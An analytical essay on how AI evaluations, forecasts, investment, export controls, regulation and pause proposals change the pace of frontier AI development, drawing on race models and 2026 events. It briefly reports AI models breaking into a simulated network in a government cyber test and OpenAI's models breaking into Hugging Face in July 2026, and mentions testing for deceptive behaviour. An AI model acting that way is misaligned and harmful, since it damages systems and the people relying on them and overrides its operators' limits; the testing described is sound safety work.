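gv − 1

Christiano's guesses of 0.5 for g and 2 for v give a net effect of zero. If only a fifth of the day comes back, the result is a loss of 0.6 days. He suspected that v was higher than 2, especially for policy, because governments respond more as AI becomes more capable. He was therefore unsure whether speeding up agents in 2023 was harmful. But on his estimate powerful AI would still arrive half a day sooner, so he was arguing that the acceleration was worth accepting, not that evaluations had no effect on pace.

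His estimate of g probably doesn't apply to agents today, because they are now among the frontier companies' main products. The estimate depended on agents receiving little investment, and he noted that g should be lower in areas that already receive a lot.

Oliver Habryka objected to another part of the argument, Christiano's view that agents were an unusually safe form of AI because they broke problems into steps people could understand. Christiano thought better agents would let companies reach a given level of ability with weaker and safer underlying models. Habryka expected companies to train agents by reinforcement learning on long, complicated tasks instead, which would make them harder to check. Companies have relied heavily on such training since late 2024, so he was largely right. He still thought sharing information about what models could do was good overall.

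Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, doubted that evaluations would help enough. He thought they might give a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for responding when a test revealed danger. If he was right, the benefits could be much smaller than Christiano hoped, while the acceleration stayed the same.

Most people in the field who gave an opinion sided with Christiano. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy and is married to Christiano, asked 47 senior people working on AI risk whether funding better measurements of AI ability would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. But respondents knew that Cotra wanted to launch the funding programme, and they did not answer anonymously, so some may have hesitated to disagree with a funder of their field.

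### Safety tests and release decisions

A safety test can bring a release forward. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and many companies have rules of the form "if a model can do this, then we must take these precautions". Open Philanthropy noted that such rules depend on accurate evaluations, and warned that evaluations of AI ability were not on track to play the role people expected. If a model stays below the danger threshold, the company can release it without further precautions. A cautious company might have waited longer without the test, so the test speeds up its release, but a careless company would have released the model anyway.

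Passing a safety evaluation may also reassure customers and officials, which can speed up sales. But some safety scores improve simply because a model becomes more capable, so the result may show little about the danger.

An alarming result may not stop a release. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published results from testing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. Both models succeeded without human help in every completed run. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute judged that the results supported OpenAI's own rating of both models' hacking ability as "Critical". Both models were already on sale. In such cases a company relies on safeguards to prevent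 misuse instead of withholding the model.

Several developers have changed or delayed releases because of safety testing:

- In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help someone make a biological or similar weapon. It released the model with stricter safeguards.
- In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed an open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and modify, so that OpenAI could run more safety tests. OpenAI had planned to release it the following week and did so on 5 August, about three weeks late.
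- In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first.

These decisions probably slowed the frontier very little. OpenAI's open-weight model was less capable than models the company already sold, so the three-week delay did not hold back the frontier. A company that restricts its best model can usually still use it for research, so the restriction mainly reduces its revenue.

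Suppose a leading company delays a model by three weeks, and the model would have increased its revenue by a quarter. The company would lose about 1 percent of its revenue over the 18 months of Gan's scenario. If its compute for capability research fell in proportion, the scenario would end about two days later. The effect would be smaller if customers bought from another frontier company in the meantime. A test that made a company retrain a model, or stop using it internally, could cause a longer delay.

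Testing doesn't always delay releases either. METR needs a week or two to measure a model's time horizon, but companies don't necessarily wait for the result. In May 2026, METR hadn't published a figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, all of which were already public. METR also slows frontier development by employing people who could otherwise help build models, but only a little, because it has about 30 staff. Painter said it has to turn down work because it can't hire enough people.

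### Evaluators who depend on AI companies

In September 2026 Mills reported that the heads of AI companies were promoting outside evaluators as a way to keep models under control, even as it became harder to see how those models reached their answers. Mills also found distrust that makes it harder for evaluators with industry ties to reassure the public.

Ties between evaluators and AI developers are easy to find. OpenAI owns most of the original FrontierMath problems. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 on the benchmark and supplied computing credits, although Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept control over what it published. Christiano led RLHF work at OpenAI before he helped found METR. None of this shows that anyone changed a result, and Epoch AI published a result unfavorable to xAI when it reported that Grok 4 scored only 2 percent on Tier 4.

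A dependent evaluator could still speed up development without falsifying anything. It might choose an easier test, accept a short deadline or word a worrying result gently, which could let a company release its model sooner. If governments and customers stop believing evaluators, good results will help sales less, but companies will also find it easier to dismiss bad ones.

Refusing all help from the companies would not solve the problem. Evaluators need a company's permission to test a model before its release. Without it, they can test the model only once it is public, when their findings can no longer delay the launch.

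## How intelligence analysis and forecasts change investment and rivalry

Unlike evaluators, intelligence analysts can usually work without a company's permission, because they rely mostly on public evidence, such as company statements, building permits and satellite photographs of data centres. To estimate the compute used to train a model, an analyst multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the fraction of that speed the software achieved, and by the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of full speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Forecasters collect many such estimates, extend the trend, and judge when AI will be able to do a given kind of work.

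Investors and governments act on intelligence analysis and forecasts about AI, even though engineers can't build much with them. Investors use them to decide how much money to put into AI companies. Governments use them to compare their country with its rivals, and may respond by spending more, loosening rules at home or restricting a rival's access to chips.

### An essay that became a fund

Forecasts matter to investors because a profit is worth more the sooner it arrives. Suppose an investor wants a return of 15 percent a year and expects shares in an AI company to be worth $100 each once its systems can do most office work. If the investor thinks that will take eight years, they should pay about $33 a share today. If a forecast persuades them that it will take only five, they should pay about $50. The company can then raise the money for the same number of chips by selling fewer shares.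 A forecast of a later date has the opposite effect.

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He used Epoch AI's public estimates of training compute to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and argued that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He also expected the US government to take charge of AI development in a race against China. In a Fortune profile, Goldman (2025) credits him with influence "from Silicon Valley to D.C."

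Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund with the same name as the essay. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that his first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund had $1.5 billion in October 2025. Roytburg says it grew to $45 billion before a crisis in July 2026, while Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* says only that it managed more than $20 billion. Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund lost 67 percent that month, which left about $10 billion. It therefore probably began July with around $30 billion.

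Much of this money went to companies that supply the AI industry. Fortune (2026) reported that the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and that it also held shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Aschenbrenner was betting that electricity and computing capacity would limit the boom. A company receives nothing when a fund buys its existing shares, but if the purchase pushes up the share price, the company can more easily raise money for new power supplies or data centres.

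The fund also owns a stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $5 billion in November 2026. Anthropic has spent little of what investors have given it, so going without the fund's money would hardly have affected it. Even if all $45 billion had paid for new AI infrastructure, it would have been about 0.6 percent of the $7 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend over five years. If frontier research had received 0.6 percent more compute, Gan's formula would give a speed-up of about one day.

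The essay may have had more influence on people who never invested in the fund. It could have persuaded other investors that the boom would last, or officials that they had little time. But ChatGPT had set off the boom more than a year earlier, and nobody has measured how much the essay added.

The fund may also have made it harder for AI suppliers to raise money for a while. In July 2026 traders began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, and some memory-chip shares fell by 30 percent. The fund had borrowed three or four dollars for every dollar of capital. When its lenders demanded more collateral, it had to sell shares, which pushed prices down further. Citadel, a larger fund, bought most of the fund's public holdings at a discount of more than 10 percent. Investors who borrow to bet on a forecast can therefore worsen a slump as well as add to a boom.

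### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Analysts can also speed up AI development by changing jobs. In 2025 three Epoch AI researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, started Mechanize. The company aims to automate the whole economy by making simulated workplaces, tests and training data. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI, which Fortune described as an industry watchdog. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, publicly called him a traitor.

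Mechanize's founders had worked at Epoch AI, which presumably helped them judge which skills AI still lacked and what those skills would be worth. That knowledge is useful for selling training data. Working there also made them well known to AI companies and investors. But AI developers already wanted such data and could make it themselves or buy it from others. If Mechanize supplies a useful training environment two months before anyone else would have, AI systems gain the relevant skill at most two months sooner.

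Three people with these skills and interests might have started a similar company without Epoch AI, so not all of that should be attributed to it. Former staff can also slow AI development. Marius Hobbhahn, who had worked at Epoch AI, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo's findings could give a company reason to delay a release.

### Two reports to Congress

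In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of China. The commission's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 report's definition of AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

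The recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner predicted a government project, but the timing doesn't show that he caused it. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study the security risks of trade with China, so its members were already inclined to see AI as a contest between the two countries. Their recommendation added official support for an explicit race to AGI.

Private companies were already spending on a larger scale than the Manhattan Project. Its spending reached about 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944, and the same share of today's economy would be roughly $120 billion a year. Goldman Sachs's forecast comes to $1.4 trillion a year. If the government added $120 billion and frontier research gained compute in proportion, Gan's scenario would end a little over two weeks sooner. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the government would compete with companies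 for the same chips and researchers.

House Homeland Security Committee (2026) staff and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party released the second report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the evidence: Airbnb uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash estimated that replacing one such model could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, so an analyst who tracked only spending would have missed most of this use.

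The first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The two Republican chairmen want an American initiative to build open-weight models, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also reject, at least for cybersecurity, the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind. They write that in September 2026 an American AI company reported that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier.

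An American AI company has an interest in making its Chinese competitors look dangerous. The government's standards institute also tested Zhipu's model, but the chairmen cite the institute only for the weaker finding that this was the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks so far.

The chairmen's concern about China predated the investigation. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood had told the select committee that China was generally considered about seven months behind, within the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months. The House Select Committee on the CCP had also published a framework by its chairman, John Moolenaar, for winning the AI race in what it called a new Cold War. The investigation added detailed evidence that American businesses were relying on Chinese models, which became an argument for public support of American ones.

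If Congress follows the recommendations, they might have little effect on how fast the frontier advances. An open-weight model that merely matches Zhipu's would still be behind the best American systems. It might also take customers from frontier companies, which would then have less to spend on research. A ban on Chinese models would push some users towards paid American ones, giving frontier companies more to spend. The warning about China's progress could affect the pace more than either recommendation if it persuades officials that slowing American companies down is too risky.

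### When knowing a rival's position makes a race riskier

It may seem obvious that rivals make better decisions when they know more about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model in which this can be false:

1. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random from between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less on cutting corners.
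2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
3. The team with the highest value of x − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures hostility. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

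Each team chooses the safety level s that is best for it, given what it expects the others to do. With two teams, a team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(1 + e). If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. In either case, s can't exceed 1.

Suppose the teams are as hostile as possible (e = 1), and the leader has a capability of 1.8 and its rival 1.6. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.9 and runs a 10 percent risk of disaster. If it learns that its rival is only 0.2 behind, it cuts safety to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. Now suppose the leader has 1.5 and the rival 0.3. If the leader knows only its own capability, it runs a 25 percent risk. If it also learns its rival's capability, it sees that it can choose complete safety and still stay ahead, so the risk falls to zero.

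Publishing capabilities therefore makes close races more dangerous and unequal ones safer. The average effect depends on µ and e:

| Hostility (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Average risk if teams know nothing | Average risk if each knows only its own capability | Average risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

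For two teams with e = 0.5, the formulas imply that publication raises the average risk if µ is above about 1.67 and lowers it if µ is below that. When each team knows only its own capability, a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as µ grows. When capabilities are public, a disaster is likely if the teams are close in capability, which becomes rare more slowly.

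Teams are safest in every row when they don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this situation in 2013. It no longer is, since companies constantly test their own models. An analyst who publishes estimates of rivals' progress today moves the race from the second-to-last column towards the last.

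Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, questioned the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. In their version, a state's chance of winning is

P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not hostility. The score k is capability minus safety, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20.

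In the model, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is high. In the plotted case, the switch comes at m = 6. When m is lower, luck matters more and a state gains little by cutting safety to stay just ahead of a close rival, so knowing that the rival is close does less harm. Discovering that a rival is far behind is still beneficial.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one. Frontier AI seems to fit that description, since companies mostly extend methods they already understand, but nobody has estimated m for AI. The models give the chance of a disaster rather than a date. They are relevant to the pace of AI development only because a team gets ahead by giving up safety, so information that leads a team to give up safety would probably also bring powerful AI sooner.

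### An experiment on racing

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tested how people behave in such a race. The analysis covered 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development moved the company forward one and a half steps instead of one, and it paid more in each round whatever the other player did.

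Each game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development risked losing everything they had earned in the game. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose it less often at 90 percent than at 60, and that unsafe choices would be linked to a player's general taste for risk. The results supported neither prediction.

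Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, with roughly double the odds in one version of the analysis. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the pattern was slightly reversed.

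The experiment can't show whether information about rivals makes races more dangerous, because every player could always see the opponent's progress. A fair test would need some pairs who couldn't see it. The stakes were also small, and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The experiment does suggest that people copy a rival's risky behaviour once they see it, so an analyst who reports that one company is cutting corners may encourage others to do the same.

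### The missile gap

The race models assume that what rivals learn about each other is true. In the late 1950s, American estimates of Soviet long-range missiles were far too high. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap", and the United States hurried to build its own missiles.

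By 1961 American officials knew better, partly from photographs taken by the first spy satellites. The United States had 40 of the missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Khrushchev later acknowledged he had been bluffing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to show how the belief that one is behind can drive a race. But the false estimate can't be the whole explanation. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so over 95 percent of the build-up came after the estimate was corrected. Some orders were probably too far along to cancel, and the Air Force wanted the missiles in any case. Better estimates didn't stop the build-up, though they may have kept it from being even larger.

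A report that overstates a rival's progress in AI, such as China's, may speed up development more than a later correction slows it down. Companies sign contracts for chips and data centres years in advance, as Anthropic has done, and will keep building even if analysts soon correct the report.

### Estimates that slow development

Accurate analysis could still prevent a race if it arrives early enough. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that a country gains less from racing if its opponent is not racing or would probably lose.

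Some evidence suggests that China and the United States are pursuing different goals in AI. According to a 2026 paper by the US–China Commission, China's official term, "general AI", refers to goals such as making factories more productive, while the American term refers to matching human intelligence. The commission also concluded, The News reported, that open models help China stay close to the frontier even though it has less compute. China could therefore be close behind the United States without trying to overtake it.

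The House investigation contains another reason for patience. The chairmen found that much of China's apparent progress depends on copying abilities from American models. If so, each American advance also helps Chinese developers, and the United States can't extend its lead much just by going faster. Better protection against copying might extend it more, but the chairmen don't conclude that American companies could then safely slow down.

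A large lead also doesn't always make a rivalry safer. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a larger gap between states lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. Showing a very hostile state that it is far behind might therefore lead it to take more risks.

Analysts could also help countries agree to slow down together. An agreement to limit large training runs would require someone to find the data centres and estimate how much computing they do, as compute trackers already try to do. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which many countries that could build weapons have accepted limits instead of racing. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI, so this benefit is still hypothetical, whereas investors already use the same estimates.

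Forecasts that powerful AI is close can persuade people to slow down, especially when they come with public warnings of extinction. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, and argues that this gives the leading companies some time to spare for safety. A government that fears China more than AI could treat the same estimate as a reason to hurry.

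## How regulation and other policy work change the pace

A government can require developers to test their models, hold them liable for accidents, keep chips from a rival country, fund research or order a pause. Only a pause is openly aimed at the pace of development, but the other measures can also change it, and not always in the direction their supporters expect.

### Testing and transparency duties

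The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, began a year later. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

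The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also guard against risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Compliance takes staff and some compute, but much of the paperwork concerns a finished model, so research on the next one can continue.

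Even the largest fine would hardly slow a frontier company. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year, so the maximum fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $2 billion, or 2 percent of its revenue over Gan's 18-month scenario. If its research compute fell by the same 2 percent, the scenario would end about four days later. The company could also pay the fine from its reserves without cutting any spending.

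Shutting a company out of Europe would have a larger effect. If a fifth of its sales were European and its research compute fell by a fifth throughout, the scenario would end about six weeks later. A company facing that loss would presumably comply, or at worst release its models late in Europe. If a new model raises revenue by a quarter, as in the earlier example of a delayed release, a three-month wait in Europe would delay the scenario by about a day and a half.

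The Commission may also struggle to use its powers. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, a European legislator complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that by March only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be its contact for enforcing the Act.

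*For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple has kept its new Siri AI off European iPhones and iPads, with no release date. But Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and it doesn't build frontier models. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, 2026) concerns privacy law and the spread of existing models. Both cases show that European rules can delay the use of AI, which affects frontier development only through lost sales.

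The same duties could raise sales if they make customers trust AI more. At a White House meeting in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "safety is how trust is earned". The Act may also help businesses that build on someone else's model, since they can complain to the Commission if the developer's documentation is inadequate. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, until December 2027 or later. The delay spares companies some costs for now, but a bank that wants to know what the law will require must wait longer.

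Older technologies offer some evidence about both effects. The economist Ariel Dora Stern found in 2017 that the first company to seek American approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device waited about seven months longer than the companies that followed it. The novelty of the technology made little difference, but waits shortened once the regulator published clear guidelines. Clear rules can therefore speed up a regulated industry, at least compared with vague rules.

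The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, seems to have slowed the development of phone apps. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Many apps earn so little that even a modest legal cost can make them unprofitable. A frontier AI company can easily afford that cost, so the study is a better guide to how the AI Act might affect small European developers than to how it might affect the frontier.

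### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its system causes. It slows development if the developer delays a model to make it safer. A large enough penalty can also prevent a release that society would regret, as the "dangerous valley" example showed. But liability can speed development up if customers buy more readily knowing that someone will compensate them for harm. Mills reports that some opponents of new AI rules, including President Trump, point to lawsuits and prosecutions as the alternative.

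Evidence from other industries suggests that liability's effect on research depends on how large the costs are. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more research spending, apparently because companies tried to design safer products, while very high costs were associated with less. A frontier AI company facing ordinary lawsuits over bad advice or lost data is probably in the low-to-moderate range, where liability encourages it to make its models more dependable, which helps sales.

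Suppliers may be more sensitive to liability. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that after American makers of plastics for medical implants began to face lawsuits over the finished devices, invention of new implants fell sharply, but invention in plastics did not. Implants were a small market for the plastics companies, so they lost little by leaving it. The companies that supply chips to frontier developers would be much less likely to leave the AI market, because AI is now their main business.

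Liability is weakest against the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and insurance may not cover the rest. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a developer too little reason to slow down to avoid such outcomes.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls are meant to slow developers in China, and they can affect the pace of AI development at the frontier differently.

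If Gan's exponent is right, a developer with half its rivals' compute falls about three and a half months further behind every year. At that rate, China would have fallen more than a year behind after four years, but the 2026 estimates put it only four to eight months behind. Perhaps the controls took away much less than half of China's compute, or the exponent is too high. Chinese developers may also have made up for the loss by copying American models, as the House investigation alleged, or by training more efficiently.

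The usual example of greater efficiency is DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had made with slower connections to comply with the American rules. DeepSeek's engineers wrote code to work around the slower connections. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which the company priced at $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. DeepSeek then published its methods, so American companies could apply them to far more chips. The controls may therefore have sped up frontier development a little.

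But cheaper training benefits any developer, and DeepSeek might have looked for the same savings even if it had had better chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but was the ban on advanced chips. That suggests the controls hindered DeepSeek more than they helped it by pushing it to train more efficiently.

The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. Huang called the policy a failure in May 2025, and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. He sells the restricted chips, so he has a strong interest in ending the controls. China had also set out to make its own advanced chips years before the controls began. The fall in Nvidia's share shows that Chinese buyers switched suppliers, but the Chinese chips add to China's compute only to the extent that they exceed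 what it would have bought from Nvidia.

Export controls may affect the frontier more by redirecting chips to other buyers than by keeping them from China. When Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a chip that it can't ship to Shenzhen goes to someone else, often an American company that builds frontier models. The controls would then speed up the frontier while slowing China. They slow the frontier only if the United States uses its longer lead to be more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes it will. He wants Washington to keep the controls while it seeks an agreement with China on safety.

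### Public compute and research funding

Public funding mostly speeds up AI development, but it is small compared with private spending. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. That is about 0.3 percent of the private spending that Goldman Sachs forecasts. If frontier research gained 0.3 percent more compute, Gan's scenario would end about half a day sooner. The actual effect should be smaller, because much of the capacity will serve universities and companies well behind the frontier.

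Funding can matter much more when a field is neglected. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small group working on neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton, when most AI researchers had lost interest in them. Members of that group later led the revival that produced today's AI. Others might have revived neural networks once faster chips arrived, but the programme cost very little, and a speed-up of even a few months would be larger than any that a gigafactory could produce. A government looking for the same return today would have to find an idea that companies are ignoring.

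Grants can also slow frontier AI development by keeping researchers in universities or moving them into safety work. This probably works mostly on people who had little interest in joining a frontier company, since grants can rarely match those companies' salaries.

### Bans, pauses and pacing

In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI companies to pause for at least six months, and none of the leading companies did. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from GovAI, set out a narrower plan in which developers would stop when their models showed dangerous abilities in tests. In the mildest version, only public pressure would make them stop. In others, developers would agree to pause, or would all use one auditor and stop if any participant's model failed. In the strictest, the law would require the tests and the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* warned that an agreement between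 competitors might break antitrust law.

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar went much further on 3 September 2026, when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules, and a search for international agreements. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition might cover models already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and its president said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent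 AI* (2026).

The bill has not become law. If it did, it would slow American companies far more than anything in the EU's Act. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, so the frontier would barely advance during that year. After that, Chinese developers could advance it, though more slowly if they still had less compute. American companies might also keep buying chips during the pause and then make up some of the lost time. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes a separate bill that would limit that problem by halting the construction of data centres.

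Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for something milder about a week after the Sanders announcement. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage if it were more capable. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once.
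2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because of antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A one-year delay that stretches 18 months of progress over 30 means working at 60 percent of the speed. As a rough estimate based on Gan's exponent, this would require giving up 64 percent of the compute for capability research, if compute is otherwise constant. Embedded evaluators could produce a delay of that size only if their findings made companies stop. The second step might also produce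 one, but no company can take it alone.

The proposal had support inside the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would match Anthropic's commitment, Elon Musk agreed with the call to slow down, and 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the government to develop ways of pacing AI. But Trump rejected a slowdown two days after the essay. He said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

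On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products the same day. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in the meantime.

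By November, Amodei was proposing a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops better AI without people. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also acknowledged that leading gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices but "accelerates the field".

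In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that Americans too often cite China as a reason not to slow down. Of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer, but leading Chinese companies have since begun to change. Tencent published outside evaluations of its latest model, and Alibaba kept its most powerful one closed. After meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. These are signs that China might accept some limits. However, Thorbecke gives no example of a Chinese company slowing its research, which an American government would want to see before slowing its own companies.

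### When attempts to slow AI backfire

A failed attempt to slow AI could speed it up by provoking opposition. The best recent evidence comes from the weeks after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that received 173 million views. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets criticising people who warn about AI and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as the claim that effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, is a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common immediately after the resignation. Many of the posts came from accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House.

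Johnston's data show that the warnings set off a backlash, but they don't show that it sped up AI. He chose accounts because they took part in the backlash, so their tweets can't show how general opinion shifted. A polling firm he cites found that AI's importance to the public had risen more in one week than in the past year, and many lawmakers called for regulation. Trump also held his position before the backlash. He revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, and he dismissed fears of extinction a day or two before Amodei's essay came out.

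To have sped up AI, the backlash would need to have done something like remove a rule or increase public funding. The Accord might be an example if it took the place of a stricter law. But it also calls for six large companies to accept outside evaluators, so it may encourage more caution than no agreement would.

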